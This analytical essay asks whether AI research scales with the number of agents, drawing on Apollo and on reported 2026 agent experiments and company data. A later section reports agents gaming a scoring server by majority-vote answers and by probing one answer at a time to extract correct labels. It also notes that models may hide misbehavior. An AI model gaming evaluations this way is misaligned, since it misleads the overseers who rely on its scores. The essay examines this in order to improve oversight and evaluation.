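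**The pace of growth** may also fall outside the range of past mobilizations. Apollo's workforce grew by about 55 percent a year between 1960 and 1965. At that rate, 30,000 AI instances would take eight years to become a million. At 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2015, they would take more than 80 years. Chan and colleagues think that once AI fully automates its own research, efficiency improvements at today's pace could expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The population of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

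If Trammell is right, how fast the workforce grows matters as much as its size. Over seven decades, scientists had time to develop better ways of sharing work, such as new specialties, journals and databases. A company that adds a million AI instances in a year has to develop its own equivalents within that year. AI could help design them, but the company would still have to find out whether they worked.

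**All research taken together** is the only comparison that includes a workforce of at least a million. The world already employs millions of researchers, and they continue to make discoveries. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands work on AI software alone, though most are not trying to improve the most advanced systems. This is good evidence that a million researchers can all do useful work at once.

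The world's researchers are not one workforce, because they grew in number over decades, nobody directs them as a whole, and they work on a vast range of subjects. The risk of duplication depends on how many people are working on each problem, not on the total. A million AI instances spread over medicine, physics and engineering could each have a separate problem, but a million working on alignment would have to share the problems of one young field. When the Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States, the number of mathematicians in the world did not change, but the particular topics they joined became more crowded.

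A single company does have one advantage over the world as a whole, because its AI instances could read one another's plans and failed experiments and so avoid some duplicated work. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* explains that separate companies cannot easily avoid duplicating one another's projects because they keep those projects secret. In one survey it cites, 67 percent of companies that did research rated trade secrets as at least somewhat important. The size of this advantage is unknown, and it could be smaller than the company's loss from having instances that think alike.

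### The verdict on the test claim

Extrapolation does not support the claim that results will be proportional to the size of the workforce. That would require an exponent of 1 both up to 400,000 workers and beyond, and Apollo provides evidence for neither. Evidence from other research suggests an exponent below 1, and Trammell's argument gives a reason to expect it to fall as the workforce grows. A planner who only widens the margin of error around a straight line will not account for the possibility that the exponent may fall.

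A company could rely less on the choice of curve by expanding in smaller steps. If it goes straight from 30,000 instances to a million, the gains predicted by curves with exponents between 0 and 1 can differ by a factor of up to 33. If it doubles the number to 60,000, the predictions can differ by a factor of at most 2, and the company can check the result before doubling again. Five doublings from 30,000 would bring the number of instances to 960,000. At each step, the company should compare the value of more instances with the value of better tools for dividing and combining their work.

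A million instances might still reach a hard goal in alignment. Even if instances beyond 400,000 added nothing, the company would have a larger research workforce than any single program has had. But alignment research could also stop benefiting from more instances after a few thousand, and we couldn't tell that from Apollo's record.

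## Checking the precedents against AI agents already at work

AI companies already have tens of thousands of agents doing research, so planners don't have to rely only on programs that ended decades ago. A million workers is about 2.5 times Apollo's workforce and 33 times Anthropic's 30,000 agents, but the agents are the same kind of worker as the instances in the test claim. To choose between the two guides, a planner has to judge whether a different kind of worker or a different scale would make the forecast less accurate.

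### Likeness of kind and closeness of scale

Suppose results follow a power law, and the planner knows only that the exponent lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Scaling up a known result to a workforce k times as large then leaves an uncertainty of

k^0.8 ÷ k^0.4 = k^0.4.

The uncertainty is a factor of 1.4 for Apollo, where k is 2.5, and a factor of 4.1 for Anthropic's agents, where k is 33. Apollo's advantage in scale therefore reduces the uncertainty by a factor of nearly 3. That advantage disappears if the planner can't tell, to within the same factor, how much an instance achieves compared with an Apollo worker. Nobody can tell this, because the two do different work, and even converting by hours ignores speed and quality.

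Today's agents also share most of the features left on the Apollo list after the irrelevant rows were removed. They are copies of a few models, they run on a limited supply of computers, and people have trouble checking their work. Only the goal may differ, because many of them work on making models more capable rather than on alignment.

A small precedent that closely resembles the case being judged should outweigh a large one that doesn't, when the differences in kind affect the outcome and nobody knows how to correct for them. The argument for the small precedent is even stronger if someone can enlarge it and watch what happens, but weaker if some new obstacle appears only at a large scale. A million agents might overwhelm tools that work well for 30,000, and we couldn't foresee that by studying today's agents. But studying Apollo would help little either, because NASA had to coordinate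 people and contractors, not copies of one model.

A precedent that is close in kind also has limits. For an experiment with nine agents, k is about 111,000, and the same formula gives an uncertainty of a factor of 100. We can't use such an experiment to forecast how much a million instances would achieve, but it can show how copies of a model behave when they work on the same problem.

### Nine agents on an alignment problem

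Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the student outgrow its teacher's mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

score = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result).

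The score runs from 0, for a student no better than its teacher, to 1, for a student that does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a store for code, and a server that scored its attempts. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method scored 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training.

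The comparison favored the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, together they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the human researchers' code for the existing methods and could invent new ones. The result is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on this problem, but it doesn't show how many researchers one agent can replace.

The agents' best method worked less well on subjects they had not used to develop it. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the experiment, reports that the method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, performance rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.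 They tested only one idea at that scale and suspect that they applied it poorly. They also found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so a score from a small experiment can overstate what a company would gain.

### How copies behave as a team

Wen and colleagues also ran the nine agents without giving them different starting points. The agents soon settled on similar ideas, and although they recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline, they fell well short of 0.97. A vague suggestion to each agent, such as to look inside the model or to reweight the data, was enough to prevent most of this.

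To track the variety of ideas, the researchers sorted them into eleven families and calculated the entropy at each stage,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of agents working in each family. If all nine work in one family, H is 0. If each works in a different one, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2. It fell quickly in the team without assigned directions and stayed higher in the other.

This is direct evidence for Trammell's worry that instances think too much alike. People can easily write a starting point for each of nine agents but not for each of a million, so the obvious solution is to ask a model for them. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few directions, and the agents made much slower progress. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

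Sharing results also gets harder as the number of agents grows. The team did best when every agent had a local copy of everyone's findings and could browse them. Searching a central database by keyword worked less well, because an agent had to know what to search for. The number of routes by which one agent's findings can reach another grows from 9 × 8 = 72 with nine agents to about a trillion with a million. At that scale no agent could read everything the others wrote, so somebody would have to decide what each agent needs to see.

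Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, which comes close to the proportional results described in the test claim. In their own experiment, however, one training run took up to two hours. Eight hundred agents could log 800 hours in a single hour, but many would still be waiting for their first result, and none could build on what another had learned from a finished run. The nine agents in the experiment had five days, which allowed many rounds of running experiments and building on the results.

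The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was correct. Limiting attempts stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours. People caught and disqualified these entries, but a company with a million instances would need a way to catch such entries without a person reading each one.

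### Ten well-defined failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried agents on more varied problems. The problems were ten failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user, and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

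The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used, to long conversations that probed the model's behavior, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results generalized better than those of the nine-agent experiment, but the most advanced models are far more than 4.7 times as large as a small research model.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which assigned directions helped. Those directions may have helped because they differed from one another, not because people had chosen them wisely. If so, a large workforce needs a source of variety more than expert guidance.

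Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly for that reason and warns that most alignment problems are not as neat. The announcement suggests that because agents can produce ideas so cheaply, the main obstacle could become evaluation, or designing tests that people can trust. The experiments support using many agents where such tests exist, but provide no evidence about problems without them.

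### Inputs and outputs at OpenAI

Company records cover far more agents than these experiments, but they are not controlled, and many measure effort. In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report on how its researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. The first figure in the table is calculated from its statement that running time had grown elevenfold, and the August figure comes from OpenAI's September report.

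| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | about 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The success rates are closer to a measure of output, but researchers also changed the tasks they delegated and may have learned which ones to keep for themselves. The averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

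In its September report, OpenAI said that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. Agents may have caused part of this rise, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier. During 2026, attendance also fell at the office hours that some teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding sessions so it could work on other improvements. This is better evidence that agents remove a real obstacle.

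OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and agents add v times what the people produce, someone who finds this a fair trade believes that

(1 − 0.4) × (1 + v) = 1,

so v is about 0.67. Spread over 5.7 agent-workdays, that makes each one worth about 0.12 of a human workday. The estimate is crude, because people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even in a hypothetical question, but it is far from treating an agent's hours as equal to a person's.

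Running time can't show where the important ideas came from, either. Researchers OpenAI interviewed attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights, but they still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

### The speed of research at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic held that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

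In a separate 11-week assessment that included interviews with about 15 employees, METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also noted that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

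Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45.

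In this equation, ten times the labor on the same computers produces 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times the progress, while ten times the labor and ten times the computers produces ten times the progress. So a company could see results grow in proportion to its agents for a while and credit the agents, even though the growth also depended on buying computers at the same rate.

The amount of extra labor behind a doubled pace is also uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates the amount from METR's result. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labor and computers matter equally, labor must grow by the square of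 that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find as the pace increases. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and stresses that ten workers do not achieve ten times as much as one. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up as much. If she is right, today's agents are more like faster researchers than additional ones, so Apollo's growing workforce is a poor comparison even before a company adds more agents.

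Her figure also gives a second estimate of what an agent's hour is worth. If Anthropic's agents ran around the clock, they would supply 12.6 times the hours of a staff of 10,000. A tenfold gain in labor would then make each agent-hour worth (10 − 1) ÷ 12.6 ≈ 0.7 of a researcher's hour, or less if the staff is smaller. OpenAI's survey implied 0.12. The estimates can differ by a factor of six even though both compare agents with people doing the same work at the same company. A comparison with Apollo's machinists and engineers would be much less certain.

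### A rough result for each tenfold increase

The same numbers allow a first check on proportional results. Adding the agents' hours to the staff's multiplies Anthropic's total labor by 13.6. If the pace of progress doubled as a result, the exponent is

log 2 ÷ log 13.6 ≈ 0.27,

and each tenfold increase in labor brings 10^0.27 ≈ 1.8 times the pace. At the top of METR's range, 2.9 times, each tenfold increase would bring about 2.6 times the pace. Proportional results would bring ten.

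This comparison has known weaknesses. Agents were already in use earlier, so labor grew by less than 13.6 times and the true exponent could be higher, but extra computing power could make it lower. The figure also describes progress in capability on well-defined tasks, and alignment research could respond differently. Still, none of these corrections would easily turn 1.8 into 10.

### A test with growing teams

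A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems by varying the number of agents and keeping the rest constant. Wen and colleagues used nine agents in both conditions they compared, so their results cannot show at what size a team stops benefiting from new members. Trammell proposes a test that would show this by giving increasingly large populations of agents the same task for a fixed period. A suitable task is reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a set standard.

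The choice of task matters because nine agents already scored 0.97 out of 1 on the weak-to-strong problem. Ninety could hardly do better, so the gains would seem to flatten no matter how useful the extra agents were. Training time leaves more room for improvement and is easy to measure, and a person can check the winning method by rerunning it.

At the nine-agent experiment's price of $22 per agent-hour, and with each agent working as many hours, five-day trials would cost roughly the following:

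| Agents | Agent-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 800 | $18,000 |
| 90 | 8,000 | $180,000 |
| 900 | 80,000 | $1.8 million |
| 9,000 | 800,000 | $18 million |
| 1,000,000 | 89 million | $2 billion |

The first four trials together cost about $20 million, 1 percent of what a million agents would cost for the same five days. Experiments on larger models would cost more. Each trial also needs repeating, because one lucky idea can decide a small team's result.

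A company could also separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, which the historical record mixes together. It could give the same task to ninety agents for five days and to nine agents for fifty days, which is 8,000 hours of work in both cases. With the task, starting point and total hours the same, any difference between the results would come mainly from working in parallel. If the nine agents achieve much more, then each hour of work is much less productive when more agents work at once.

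The trials should also vary how computing power is divided. In one set, each agent should get the same amount for experiments, so a team ten times as large has ten times as much. In another, each team should get the same total, regardless of size. Comparing the two would show whether large teams are held back by too little computing power or by agents getting in one another's way. The company could then repeat the test on an alignment task with a trustworthy score, since coordination that works for making training faster may not work for finding deception.

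### Stating the prediction first

The test is a fair check on Apollo only if planners write down what they expect before they see the result. Suppose they consider four rules equally likely and expect measurement error of about a factor of 1.4 either way. They then find that a team ten times as large achieves three times as much. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's starting probability by how likely the result was under that rule, then rescales the four products so that they add up to 1.

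| Rule | Predicted gain from ten times the agents | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional results | 10 times | 25% | 0.2% |
| Exponent of 0.8 | 6.3 times | 25% | 10% |
| Exponent of 0.4 | 2.5 times | 25% | 89% |
| Ceiling already reached | none | 25% | 0.6% |

The result is invented, but the calculation shows that one good experiment can quickly settle a question that Apollo's history leaves open. If the team had achieved nine times as much, the result would have supported the proportional rule instead. Each further tenfold increase needs a new prediction, because the exponent may fall as teams grow.

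Recent predictions about AI research have been both too low and too high. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other forecasts were too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections with company data on the longest tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI recorded and 41 times those Google recorded.

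Both kinds of error are possible at once, since agents can speed up research considerably while still failing at long tasks. The prediction also has to specify a measure, because someone who forecast only that AI would "transform research" could now claim to have been right on either set of numbers.

### Observations that would separate the rival views

Company data alone may not settle the larger argument about where AI research is heading. The workshop behind CSET's report found that people on each side could explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a basic limit and the other sees a problem with its software tools. If no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or one may exist that has not started to matter yet. METR's failure to find an obvious bottleneck at Anthropic can be read either way, and so can Trammell's ceiling.

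CSET describes four ways automation could unfold. The last column below lists suggested observations that would count against each one, provided its supporters agree to them beforehand.

| View | Expected course | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next | AI's share keeps rising but the pace stops increasing |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but the gains become too small to sustain acceleration | The pace keeps increasing as AI's share rises |
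| Amdahl's law | A few tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest | AI takes over those tasks and the pace jumps |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | People's remaining work shrinks without new tasks replacing it |

Under both of the first two views, AI's share of the work should rise, so the increase in the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude, from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, doesn't show which is right. The two views differ about the pace, which METR measured. To tell the last two views apart, a company would have to record how its researchers spend their time. Under Amdahl's law, they would spend more and more of it on the same few tasks, but if the pie were expanding, they would keep taking on unfamiliar ones.

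*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would supply much of this evidence. Companies could easily track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time, and how much computing power goes to each use. Randomized trials that compare people with and without AI would take more effort. For alignment, the most important proposal is to measure safety research separately from capability research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide misbehavior. A company-wide figure could therefore show research speed doubling even if the alignment team had barely sped up.

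They also want companies to track the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve. More agents produce more code and more decisions to review, while a company may employ fewer people to review them, though AI can help with the reviewing. A planner could estimate the gap by rechecking a sample of accepted results and counting the errors that reviewers missed. If that count rises as the number of agents grows, part of the apparent growth in output is mistakes.

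### The verdict on the test claim

The AI agents already at work are better evidence than Apollo on whether research results grow in proportion to labor, and that evidence is against it. Anthropic's figures suggest that ten times the labor increases the pace of research roughly twofold, or somewhat more. In the nine-agent experiment, copies of a model converged on the same ideas unless someone assigned them different directions. A company that still expects proportional results can test a thousandfold increase, from nine agents to 9,000, for about $20 million before paying for a million agents.

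Small teams of AI agents have outperformed experienced researchers on several alignment problems where results can be scored. This is more encouraging evidence that AI instances can reach a hard goal in alignment than anything in Apollo's record, but it covers only problems of that kind. For the rest of alignment research, a company would get more from its next thousand agents if it first had tests that the agents could not cheat.
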